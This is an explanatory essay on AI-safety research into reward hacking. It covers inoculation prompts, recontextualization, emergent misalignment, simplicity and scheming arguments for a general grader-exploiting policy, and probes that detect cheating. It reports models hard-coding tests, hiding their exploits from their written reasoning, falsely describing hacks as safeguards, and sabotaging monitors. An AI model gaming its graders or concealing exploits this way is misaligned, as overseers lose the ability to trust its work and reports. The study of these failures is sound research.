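Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming problems in which every example answer hard-coded the visible test. With inoculation, the model exploited the test less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it performed better than before training, probably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, worked much worse.

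Tan and colleagues show that the effect can be selective. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in all-capitals Spanish. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three sets of examples: insecure code, the score-gaming answers from *School of Reward Hacks*, and harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on the score-gaming answers still gamed scores. As in the Qwen experiment, the prompt reduced the behaviour it described, which here was malice rather than the exploit.

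### How much an instruction protects

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect. Let T₀ be how often the starting model exploits on ordinary prompts, Tₛ how often it does so when instructed to, and T\* the rate that training rewards. After inoculated training, the rate on ordinary prompts is

T₀ + k × (T\* − Tₛ),

where k is the share of the change that carries over from instructed to ordinary prompts.

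Suppose the starting model exploits 5% of the time, every training example contains an exploit, and k is 0.8. An instruction that raises the starting model's rate to 40% leads to a final rate of 5 + 0.8 × 60 = 53%. One that raises it to 90% leads to only 13%. Designers can therefore compare instructions on the starting model before training. In four of the five cases in the paper, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour also protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

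The fifth case was Qwen2-7B. None of the instructions made the starting model exploit the tests, yet they still protected it. According to the formula, that requires a low k, meaning that the model learned to exploit the tests mainly when instructed to. This protection is less reassuring, because the exploit is still there and another prompt might bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that a short test prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back misalignment in models inoculated during training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) is, according to its subtitle, about how common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers.

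Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on agreeing with users' sums, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave". An instruction can also block wanted traits along with unwanted ones. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4.1 mini empathy without playfulness, asking for playful answers in training prevented it from learning either, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

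### Permission during reinforcement learning

Inoculation prompting also worked in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, where the model kept hacking without the wider misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe the technique as the most reliable mitigation tested there and repeat the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

The environment has 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model can pass by exiting early or hard-coding the answers. The misconduct score averages ten measures, including disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague. Over five runs, models that learned to hack without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

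Jose and Stastny report that one replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in open models. Those models had shown uneven misconduct to begin with, which may have left less to prevent and made any benefit harder to detect.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably, defended this view in debates, and approved of its own hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, however, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than the five runs without them (p = 0.008, the lowest possible value with nine runs).

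Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents backfired, while the prompts worked, because the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment, even though the model learned from them to speak well of hacking. In a further test, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views made models adopt those views after they learned to hack. The method may therefore be able to create a new association but not override an old one. Whatever the explanation, asking the model for its opinion of hacking before training would have led to the wrong prediction.

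### Forbidding what training rewards

If permission reduces the spread, a prohibition might increase it. The warning given to Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b had almost no such effect. After about 50 training steps, the only change was slightly more hacking on ImpossibleBench. But the models had already learned to hack before they were given the warning, so this is a weak test of what happens when a model learns to hack against instructions from the start.

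*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) ran that version with four open models. The system prompt described three exploits and then asked for them, permitted them, made no judgement, forbade them, or added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. All four models learned to hack under every prompt, though the prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it. The table gives the share of confirmed hacks that the model acknowledged in its written reasoning.

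| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for hacks | 98.0% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| Permits hacks | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| No judgement | 2.0% | 97.7% | 20.3% | 100.0% |
| Forbids hacks | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| Calls hackers misaligned | 1.0% | 1.7% | 59.3% | 89.9% |

In the other cases, the model left the exploit out of its reasoning or presented it as legitimate. The smaller Qwen model could still identify the exploits as reward hacks when asked about them in general, but when asked about its own use of them, it often claimed they prevented reward hacking. A prohibition can therefore make hacking much harder to notice while barely reducing it. Hu and colleagues did not measure wider misconduct after this training.

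They did measure whether one model's exploit spreads to another through shared code, without further training. They used models that had learned about the exploits from documents, not from the prompts in the table. After seeing ten passing submissions from the larger Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Nobody has tested whether permissions or prohibitions during the first model's training would change these rates.

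### Hacking learned from honest answers

In all these experiments, the grader was flawed or the example answers were bad. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) also removed that cause in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect visible test, so the model could pass every test only by adding a special case to its code. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time.

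The experimenters then threw away every hack. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, used an AI judge to filter the rest, and checked the data by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original system prompt and another copy without it.

The first copy hacked less on new problems of the same kind, as expected. The second hacked significantly more, although it had trained only on honest solutions.

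The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. With the system prompt removed, nothing in the remaining prompt explained why the reasoning discussed the tests, so the second copy learned to reason about them unprompted. This sometimes led it to special-case them.

Data from GPT-4o-mini also increased hacking in GPT-4o, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden signals that pass only between copies of one model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini hacked often before training, and the same data made them hack less. But in every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The honest endings seem to reduce hacking while the reasoning increases it, and the net effect depends on how often the model hacked before training. Azarbal and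 colleagues had not tried training on the code alone, without the reasoning, which is an obvious next test.

### Swapping the prompt on purpose

The same swap can work in the other direction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an answer y to a prompt x, with advantage A, changes the model's parameters in the direction

A × ∇ log π(y | x).

Recontextualization leaves y and A alone but changes the prompt in the update to x′:

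A × ∇ log π(y | x′).

In the experiment with honest answers, x encouraged hacking and x′ did not. To reduce hacking, a designer would do the reverse, collecting answers under an ordinary prompt and then training as if the prompt had asked for hacks. If an exploit earns a high reward, the model then mostly learns to exploit when asked. Wichers and colleagues proposed this reversed setup for reinforcement learning. Azarbal and a larger team tested recontextualization in October 2025, and Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce exploits in reinforcement learning.

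This has an advantage over keeping the permission in the prompt throughout training, which makes the model more likely to try exploits while collecting rewards and, as Jose and Stastny note, can speed up hacking. The disadvantage is that the model might never have written y in reply to x′, so the update no longer follows the exact gradient of expected reward under either prompt.

### Whether a better grader is enough

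Better graders help. When Jose and Stastny fixed the exploits in their environment, the model never learned to hack and showed no comparable rise in misconduct. A designer who can fix every grader has little need for inoculation.

But in the experiment with honest answers, the filter on final answers was as good as a grader can be, and hacking still rose or fell depending on the prompt. A grader that also scored the reasoning could have rejected the suspicious examples, but that might have taught the model to hide such thoughts.

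How often this matters in practice is unclear. Azarbal and colleagues think it is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because it uses the same prompt for collecting answers and for training on them. However, as a reader of their post pointed out, developers sometimes deliberately train without the prompt so that the model learns the benefits of a carefully written one. Filtering final answers would not make that procedure safe.

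### Is the prompt part of the decision problem?

A defender of the single-environment theory could reply that these runs involve different decision problems. The state includes everything the model has read, so a run with an inoculation prompt starts from different states than a run without one. The theorems allow different problems to have different solutions.

This accurately describes each run. An inoculated model learns to exploit in states that contain permission. It visits only those states in training, and its visit counts and returns are well defined there.

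The theory does not predict what happens in states without permission to exploit. If every training prompt contains the permission, a policy that exploits only when permitted and one that always exploits have identical visit counts and earn identical rewards in training. On ordinary prompts, which lack the permission, only the second policy exploits. Adding these prompts to the problem with a weight of zero would not distinguish the policies, and giving them a positive weight would mean training on them, which is a different experiment.

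The prompt's meaning is a further difficulty for the theory. Tan and colleagues compared an inoculation prompt about subtle errors in code with a very similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. If the reward doesn't depend on which of the two prompts is present, swapping them only renames the states, so Skalse and colleagues' definition, applied to all possible policies, must give the same result for both. The model generalizes differently because it learned the words' meanings in earlier training.

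Jose and Stastny's documents are even harder to explain with this reply, because they changed the model before reinforcement learning began, so the difference was in the starting parameters, which are not part of the state. The reply also doesn't help with the honest answers, where the second copy hacked more on the same kind of prompt it had trained on.

### What a definition would need

A definition of hackability across environments therefore needs more inputs than two rewards and a policy set. The comparison for each input in the table changes that input and keeps the others fixed or nearly fixed.

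| Input | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Repair the graders | Llama shows no comparable rise in misconduct |
| Held-out environments | Test beyond software | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b hack much less |
| Learner | Train on honest answers under a different prompt from the one that produced them | GPT-4o-mini hacks more |
| Starting model | Add documents that approve of hacking | Llama shows more misconduct after learning to hack |
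| Training prompts | Permit the exploit | Llama hacks without the wider misconduct |
| Test prompts | Mention code security | Misalignment returns in inoculated GPT-4.1 |

The learner here includes the update rule, the length of training and any penalty for drifting from the starting model. One could then define spread as

Σ vᵢ × [Eᵢ(L(M, D, p), q) − Eᵢ(L(M, D⁰, p), q)].

L(M, D, p) is the model that learner L produces from starting model M, training environments D and training prompts p. D⁰ is D with repaired graders. Eᵢ is the rate of exploits in held-out environment i under test prompts q, averaged over repeated runs. vᵢ is the weight given to that environment. Replacing Eᵢ with a rate of misconduct would cover the results on emergent misalignment.

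Comparing the trained model with a copy trained on sound graders misses hacking learned from honest answers. That experiment had no flawed grader to repair, so D and D⁰ are the same and the difference is zero. Comparing the trained model with the starting model would show the increase in hacking, so a usable definition has to state which comparison it uses.

Any such definition also loses the main advantage of Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which can be applied without any training. Applying the definition requires running the training, unless there is a theory of how the learner generalizes. The inoculation formula is a small step towards such a theory, since it predicts the result of training from measurements of the starting model. However, it still depends on k, which itself measures how far behaviour carries over from one prompt to another.

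## The simplicity argument for a general grader-exploiting policy

When several policies earn the same reward in training, something other than reward has to decide which one the model ends up with. One proposal is that training favours the simplest. If that is right, a model that meets enough different exploits should stop learning them one at a time and learn to exploit graders in general. The argument runs as follows:

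1. Many training environments reward exploits, and the exploits differ between environments.
2. A model that stores each exploit separately needs a longer description for every exploit it adds.
3. A single procedure for working out what the grader rewards, and then producing it, has a roughly fixed length.
4. Among policies that earn the same reward, training favours the one with the shortest description.
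5. So with enough varied exploits, training produces the general procedure.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument combines narrower claims from several works. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) links variety to compression. It argues that training tends to favour compressed policies, and that a policy that searches for good actions can compactly replace a long list of memorised responses. The search could serve any objective, and the paper doesn't single out graders.

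Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argues from reward rather than simplicity. In her scenario, a company trains a model on many kinds of computer work, with people judging most of the results. When the judges are wrong, the model gets more reward by telling them what they already believe. For example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would get more reward by hiding its knowledge that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra calls the policy of looking as good as possible to the judges, whatever they intended, "playing the training game". This policy gets more reward than an honest one if dishonesty increases reward in even a few training situations. More careful judges change which behaviors are rewarded, but the model can still play the training game.

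If there are no such situations, the two policies tie. Cotra suspects that the training game would still be more likely but doesn't defend that claim. She also notes that a model can memorise one narrow kind of text but needs some grasp of how the world works to predict many kinds very accurately. She uses this to explain how models become capable, and the simplicity argument applies the same reasoning to exploits.

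Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023) discusses the simplicity of goals in schemers, which are models that score well in training as a means to gaining power later. Since a great many goals could motivate scheming, training could pick a very simple one. Carlsmith thinks this simplicity advantage is probably real but quite small. He treats a model that pursues reward for its own sake as a separate type, so his estimates need some adjustment before they apply to a grader-exploiting policy.

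### Counting the bits

The numbers in this calculation are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose each exploit takes 40 bits to specify, which is enough to pick one possibility out of about a trillion. Suppose the general procedure takes 2,000 bits, plus 10 for each environment to record where the clues about its grader are. For N environments with a different exploit in each, a list of the exploits takes 40N bits and the procedure takes 2,000 + 10N. The two lengths are equal when 30N = 2,000, so the procedure is shorter for 67 or more environments.

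| Environments | Separate exploits | General procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 bits | 2,100 bits |
| 67 | 2,680 bits | 2,670 bits |
| 100 | 4,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 40,000 bits | 12,000 bits |

N has to count distinct exploits, though, and a collection can have many environments but few exploits. If 1,000 environments run on ten test harnesses, ten stored exploits can cover them all in 400 bits, plus the bits needed to recognise the harness. GPT-OSS 120b's fake command shell needed only one stored exploit for a whole collection, so premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks.

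### An honest policy with a few exceptions

The comparison so far assumes that every environment rewards an exploit. In most real collections, honest work presumably earns the highest reward in many environments, so a third candidate is a policy that does the task as asked except in listed environments. Suppose the honest rule takes 300 bits and each exception takes 50, with 40 to describe the exploit and 10 to identify one environment among about 1,000.

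The next table compares this policy with two versions of the general procedure. One needs the 10 bits per environment. The other finds the clues by reading the files, so it stores nothing about individual environments.

| Environments where an exploit pays, out of 1,000 | Honest with exceptions | General procedure, 10 bits per environment | General procedure, nothing stored per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
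| 10 | 800 bits | 12,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 34 | 2,000 bits | 12,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100 | 5,300 bits | 12,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 234 | 12,000 bits | 12,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 500 | 25,300 bits | 12,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

If the general procedure stores 10 bits per environment, it is the shorter description only when exploits earn reward in more than 23.4% of environments. In larger collections this threshold falls toward 20%, the ratio of 10 bits to 50, but never below it. If the procedure stores nothing about individual environments, the threshold is a number of exploits rather than a share of environments. Any 35 distinct exploits are enough, even in a collection of a million environments. The true number for a collection that large is a little lower, because identifying each exception would take more bits.

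If each environment adds complexity to the exploiting policy, designers can avoid the problem this argument describes by keeping flawed graders below a fifth of the collection. If the added complexity is zero, fixing the graders in 99% of a large collection may not help. It is probably closer to zero for a model that can open files and read instructions.

Reward also limits how many exceptions a model will learn. Hard-coding the date gains 0.25 in the date task, or 0.00025 on average if that is one environment in 1,000. With ten such environments, the honest policy without any exceptions loses only 0.0025, which is also the most the general procedure could gain. A difference this small might not affect which policy training produces. Carlsmith makes the same point about his own comparisons. Such small effects matter only if training optimises very hard, and they could easily be outweighed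 by accidents such as how early the developers stop training.

### What "simple" means

The calculation used bits without a definition of what they measure. Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of simplicity that people often conflate. One is the length of the program needed to reproduce what the network does. Another is the number of parameters the network uses to do it. People also call a hypothesis simple when they mean that it was likely to begin with. In this last sense, the claim that training favours simple policies is true by definition and doesn't help identify which policies those are.

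Program length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore, but a fixed amount decides the result of this argument. If a different language made the general procedure 10,000 bits longer and changed nothing else, the break-even point in the first table would move from 67 environments to 400.

Measuring simplicity by the number of parameters avoids having to choose a description language, and training has only a limited number of parameters to use. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to expect a preference for simplicity, because a network that does a job with fewer parameters can use the rest to earn reward elsewhere. He also mentions experiments in which networks with random parameters computed simple functions more often than complicated ones. This kind of preference would exist before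 the network received any reward.

The most relevant measure of a goal's complexity is probably how much it adds to what a pretrained model already knows. Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit on the size of a concept in a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of the parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, one concept takes up at most about a million parameters. But any capable model will have the concepts of honesty and reward whatever it pursues, so a goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

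Suppose the general procedure needs only a 50-bit pointer to what the model already learned about tests and examiners in pretraining, plus the 10 bits per environment. If each separate exploit takes 40 bits, the procedure is shorter than a list of exploits once there are two environments. But pretraining also teaches a model the common exploits, such as ending a program with a success code. If each of these takes only 10 bits to specify, the list takes 10N bits and the procedure takes 50 + 10N, so the list is shorter however many environments there are. Pretraining shortens the description of every candidate policy, and the argument gives no way to tell which it shortens most.

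The simplicity argument also depends on whether the policies differ only in their goals. Carlsmith describes a 2022 toy analysis by Evan Hubinger that adds up the complexity of a model's picture of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and lets only the goal vary. Carlsmith doubts that real models divide so neatly into these parts. A schemer's additional reasoning might need extra parameters. So might a policy that has to find the grader, predict the grade and adjust its work accordingly, none of which an honest policy needs to do.

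### How strongly training prefers simple policies

Some versions of premise 4 are implausibly strong. Suppose each extra bit in a policy's description halved the chance that training would produce it. At 100 environments, the list is 1,000 bits longer than the general procedure, so the procedure would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Invented numbers can't justify such extreme odds, and small changes to those numbers would reverse the odds, which is a good reason to doubt that training works this way.

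Carlsmith has a similar worry about goals. If training selected very strongly for simplicity, and nothing else about its course mattered, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, just because that was the simplest goal. He finds this implausible. It seems more likely that a model picks up goals connected with what it did in training. Graders are connected with everything it did in training, so this correction may make the general procedure more likely, but it also makes the honest policy more likely.

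Simplicity arguments also need care when applied to goals. A preference for simplicity works well when a network learns facts, perhaps because the real patterns behind the facts tend to be simple, but Carlsmith points out that goals have no true pattern for the network to match. A grader-exploiting policy falls somewhere in between. Its beliefs about what graders reward can be true or false, so a preference for simplicity should help it learn them. The same reasoning doesn't extend to its tendency to act on those beliefs.

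People sometimes confuse the simplicity argument with the counting argument, which in its strict form claims that scheming is likely because so many goals would lead to it. Critics reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost always fail on new data, since far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize well. Networks often do well on new data, so training can't be giving every function equal weight. Carlsmith describes the strict version without endorsing it, and gives some weight only to a looser version, which he regards as a reason for agnosticism.

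Although simplicity favors a general procedure for exploiting graders, someone who believes the strict counting argument should expect a list of specific exploits. A model with a list could do anything in an environment that isn't on it, so there are far more ways to have a list than to have the general procedure.

### The cost of thinking

Using a stored exploit is faster than running the general procedure, which has to look for evidence about the grader and reason about it in every episode. For schemers, Carlsmith weighs this kind of extra reasoning against the benefit of a simpler goal. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps per input and uses ten of them, or 0.1% of its computation, to work out that it should do well in training. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He tentatively concludes that the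 extra reasoning outweighs the gain in simplicity, though either could be too small to matter.

For a grader-exploiting policy the comparison is less one-sided. Such a model's goal is already what the grader rewards, so it doesn't have to reason from a more distant goal. It can also skip the honest work whenever it finds an exploit. But it has to search. Suppose looking for the grader lowers the reward by 0.02 through a penalty on long sessions, and an exploit raises it by 0.25 where there is one. Looking every time then increases average reward only if more than 8% of environments contain an exploit. A model that can tell from the instructions where a search is worthwhile would lose less reward to searching.

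Carlsmith notes that a model might store a conclusion such as "do well in training" instead of working it out each time, and that training might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal behind it. Similarly, if a model meets the same environment hundreds of times, the quickest policy is to remember the exploit and skip the reasoning. Pressure for speed could therefore replace a general procedure with separate habits in familiar environments, leaving the procedure useful only in new ones.

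A related objection is that a model with many small habits suited to particular tasks might outperform one that reasons about each grader from scratch. As an analogy, Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will be paid at the end and wants the money for something else. The first will probably stack better because he has developed tastes and habits suited to bricks. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this objection, and a model can have both the habits and the reasoning.

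### Does the order of learning decide?

Premise 4 compares finished policies. Training moves through a sequence of policies and can stop at one that isn't the simplest.

The usual training method gives a specific reason to expect this. Once a model exploits an environment in every attempt, those attempts all earn the same reward, so the environment stops affecting the model. A model that has already learned 500 exploits separately therefore gets no extra reward for replacing them with a shorter procedure. Any pressure to simplify would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from other tasks that need the parameters.

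In a new environment, even a crude ability to work out what a grader checks will help a model find some exploits sooner, and training will strengthen whatever led to them. So the simplicity argument should apply best when developers keep adding environments with new flaws, and worst when they repeat a fixed set until the model has mastered it. No published experiment seems to have compared these two approaches.

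Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) raises a more basic objection, which is that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action but doesn't give the model a desire for reward. A model that hard-codes a date without thinking about a grader has no thoughts about graders for reward to strengthen, and it can keep collecting reward this way indefinitely. Training therefore can't favor a general grader-exploiting policy for its simplicity if the model never tries that policy.

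That objection is weaker for language models than it was for agents that learned a game from scratch. Pretrained models already have plenty of knowledge about tests and examiners, and OpenAI's o3 wrote about graders increasingly often during training. Reward can now strengthen such thoughts. But the essay still explains why the result should depend on what a model happens to think while it succeeds, which a count of bits does not measure.

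Wu and Tang (2026) provide evidence in *From Rebound to Remedy* that the course of training matters. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems, and let them overwrite the function that tested their solutions. A program received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed. In roughly the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote real tests that their own solutions failed. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25. After that, they began replacing the tests again, but with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became their dominant behavior. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds for each model.

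Whether the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward they earned from honest solutions in the middle phase. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, while Llama, which solved fewer, did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to cheating sooner. Lowering the limit reduced how much training reinforced honest solutions, but it didn't change the problems or the exploit, so neither the honest policy nor the cheating one became simpler to describe.

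### Identical in training

In the behavioural selection model, patterns of thought inside an AI model compete for influence during training. A pattern gains influence if it causes actions that lead training to keep it. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which shares an author with the original model, very different patterns can succeed. One aims at reward, or something close to it. Another aims at long-term power and seeks reward as a means. A third is a kludge of separate aims that happen to suit the training tasks, such as hard-coding test cases or flattering users. If only one behaviour earns the most reward, all three will produce it.

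This supports the starting point of the simplicity argument but not its conclusion. It shows why reward alone can't determine whether training produces a list or a general procedure. In the model, a kludge that covers the training tasks is as fit to survive as any other pattern. But *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent reward-seeker would find creative ways to get what it wants as new opportunities arise, while a kludge fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out strategies with no precedent there.

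The same post concedes that its model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could be the main influence on those motives. Culture and evolution both strongly shape human motives, and the author expects AI motives to keep developing after release once systems have better memory and communicate more. An AI could then finish training with a list of exploits and develop a general policy later, by noticing what its habits have in common.

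### When the general solution is easier to learn

Experiments on emergent misalignment give the best evidence that training can prefer a general solution to a narrow one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The models tended to become harmful in general, although the examples covered only medicine. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to penalize changes to its answers on other subjects. The general solution fitted the examples better for a given size of parameter change and was less affected by random disturbance.

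This is close to what premise 4 requires. The narrow solution was available and fitted the data, but training moved towards the general one because it was simpler relative to the existing network. Although the examples contained only bad medical advice, "give bad advice" seems to be a shorter description for a pretrained model than "give bad advice about medicine", which adds a restriction.

This result may not extend to graders. These models were trained to imitate examples, without a grader. Harmful characters are also common in the text that models learn from, so a general tendency to do harm may be unusually easy to learn. It isn't clear that "do whatever the grader rewards" is as easy to learn, or that "exploit this kind of test" is harder. In most of the reinforcement learning experiments on coding exploits, cheating spread less far beyond the training tasks than harm did in these models.

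### Whether different exploits look alike inside the model

If a general procedure lies behind many exploits, they should have something in common inside the network. Wu and Tang looked for it using pairs of sentences about situations outside programming. In one pair, a worker judged by how many support tickets they close either closes them without fixing anything or solves the underlying problems. In another, someone running a satisfaction survey either primes the participants to answer favourably or tries to give them a good experience. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in the network's activity between the two halves of such pairs to get a direction, which they call "shortcut". They then measured how far the network's activity lay along this direction while it worked on the programming problems.

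The shortcut direction separated cheating attempts from the rest with an AUC of 97.0, meaning that a randomly chosen cheating attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time. Chance is 50%. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style had AUCs between 51 and 57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating much less closely than the shortcut direction did. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent cheating mainly as taking an easy opportunity, with little representation of deception or of the evaluator.

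That reading is open to question, because the shortcut sentences are themselves about metrics and evaluators. The worker with the tickets, for example, is gaming a measurement. "Gaming a score" may be a more accurate description of the direction. If so, the result favours the simplicity argument more than the label suggests, because the network represents closing tickets, priming a survey and rewriting a test similarly. The direction also barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 before and after (1 would be identical). The network therefore already had the concept before training, and a general policy would only have had to use it.

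But the experiment covers one kind of exploit in programming, so it can't show that two different learned exploits rely on the same thing. The direction also might not cause the cheating. When Wu and Tang reduced the reward of attempts with high shortcut scores, Phi-4-mini's rate of cheating after training fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. A penalty based on an ordinary AI judge's opinion of each attempt lowered it to 31.6%, so any fairly accurate detector of cheating might have had a similar effect.

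Beigi and colleagues compared several kinds of exploit in the reward model, not in the model being trained. They tested whether their Auditor, trained to detect one kind of exploit, could detect another. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on needlessly long answers, or the reverse, it scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the same measure, where 0.5 is chance. When one of the two kinds was gaming code tests, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.84 for an Auditor trained and tested on code.

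This pattern doesn't match the behaviour in the same paper. Training on code produced the strongest spread to other exploits, including the large rise in sycophancy, yet the reward model's representations of code exploits were the least similar to those of the other exploits. Either the trained model had a shared representation of code exploits and sycophancy that the reward model lacked, or behaviour can spread without one. Nobody has examined the trained model's internals to find out which.

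Even a shared representation of exploits wouldn't prove that a model has a general grader-exploiting policy. The model could recognise all its exploits as gaming the score and still rely on a separate trigger for each.

### An experiment to tell them apart

The simplicity argument predicts that more varied exploits make a general policy more likely. The results for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b suggest that variety may instead produce a toolkit. An experimenter could test the two possibilities by training copies of one starting model on different numbers of distinct exploits, for example 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. Every copy should get the same number of environments, share of flawed environments, difficulty and amount of training. Each would also need a control copy trained on repaired graders.

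The experimenter should count the exploits that the models actually use, because models could use a single trick, like the fake command shell, throughout a run with 300 planned exploits.

The two views predict different results as the number of exploits rises:

| Measurement | General policy | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits in new tasks unlike the training tasks | Little change at first, then a marked rise | Stay low |
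| Exploits in new tasks like the training tasks | Rise along with the others | Rise steadily as the list covers more cases |
| Training needed to learn one more unrelated exploit | Falls sharply | Stays about the same |
| Effect of new information about what the grader prefers | Grows | Little change |

The measurement in the third row is the least familiar and may be the most useful. A model with a general procedure should need very little training to exploit a new flaw, even one that has nothing in common with the old ones, whereas a model with a toolkit has to find each new exploit by chance, as it did the earlier ones. The measurement in the fourth row could use the method of Højmark and colleagues, who gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

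The bit counts are invented, so there is no reason to expect the change at 67 exploits or at any other number from the calculations. A gradual rise in every row would be hard to interpret, since a model may develop a general procedure for some families of graders and keep separate tricks for the rest. To test the role of learning order, the experimenter could train two copies on the same 300 exploits. One copy would get them a few at a time, and the other would train repeatedly on the full set from the start. If only the first copy became general, the length of the final policy could not explain the difference, because both policies would have to cover the same exploits.

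## Minimax regret and adversarially chosen environments

In the experiment on learning order, people choose the environments. A training procedure can instead search for environments where the model falls furthest short of the best possible performance. This search can keep the model from learning the wrong goal when the reward is correct, but it can lead the model directly to exploits when the grader is flawed.

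### Levels and regret

The theory uses an underspecified MDP, which leaves some details of the environment open. In a maze, these might be the positions of the walls and the goal. Each way of filling them in is a level, written θ. Each level has its own starting states and transition probabilities, but all levels share the same states, actions and reward function. Levels are therefore much like the environments in a mixture, except that nobody has to fix in advance how often each one occurs.

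The expected regret of a policy π in level θ is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. If the best policy for a level earns 0.95 on average and the model earns 0.90, the model's regret is 0.05. The minimax expected regret objective looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

minimise over π the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ).

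Here Λ is any probability distribution over levels, and G(π, Λ) is the average regret under Λ. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst distribution can put all its weight on the worst level. Ordinary training instead maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels, which is called domain randomization.

### Why regret and not the lowest return

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows why it works badly to have an adversary pick the levels where the model earns least. In the paper's example, one level is worth solving and no model can gain anything in the other.

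| Policy | Return in level 1 | Return in level 2 | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Policy A has the higher minimum return, but it gets 100 less than policy B in the first level and only 1 more in the second. Minimax regret selects policy B because regret is measured against the best possible return in each level, so a policy isn't penalised for a level in which no policy does well.

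The problem also appears in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, using an adversary that looked for mazes where the mouse got low returns. In most runs, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes it started from. The mouse can't learn anything from a maze in which it never reaches the cheese.

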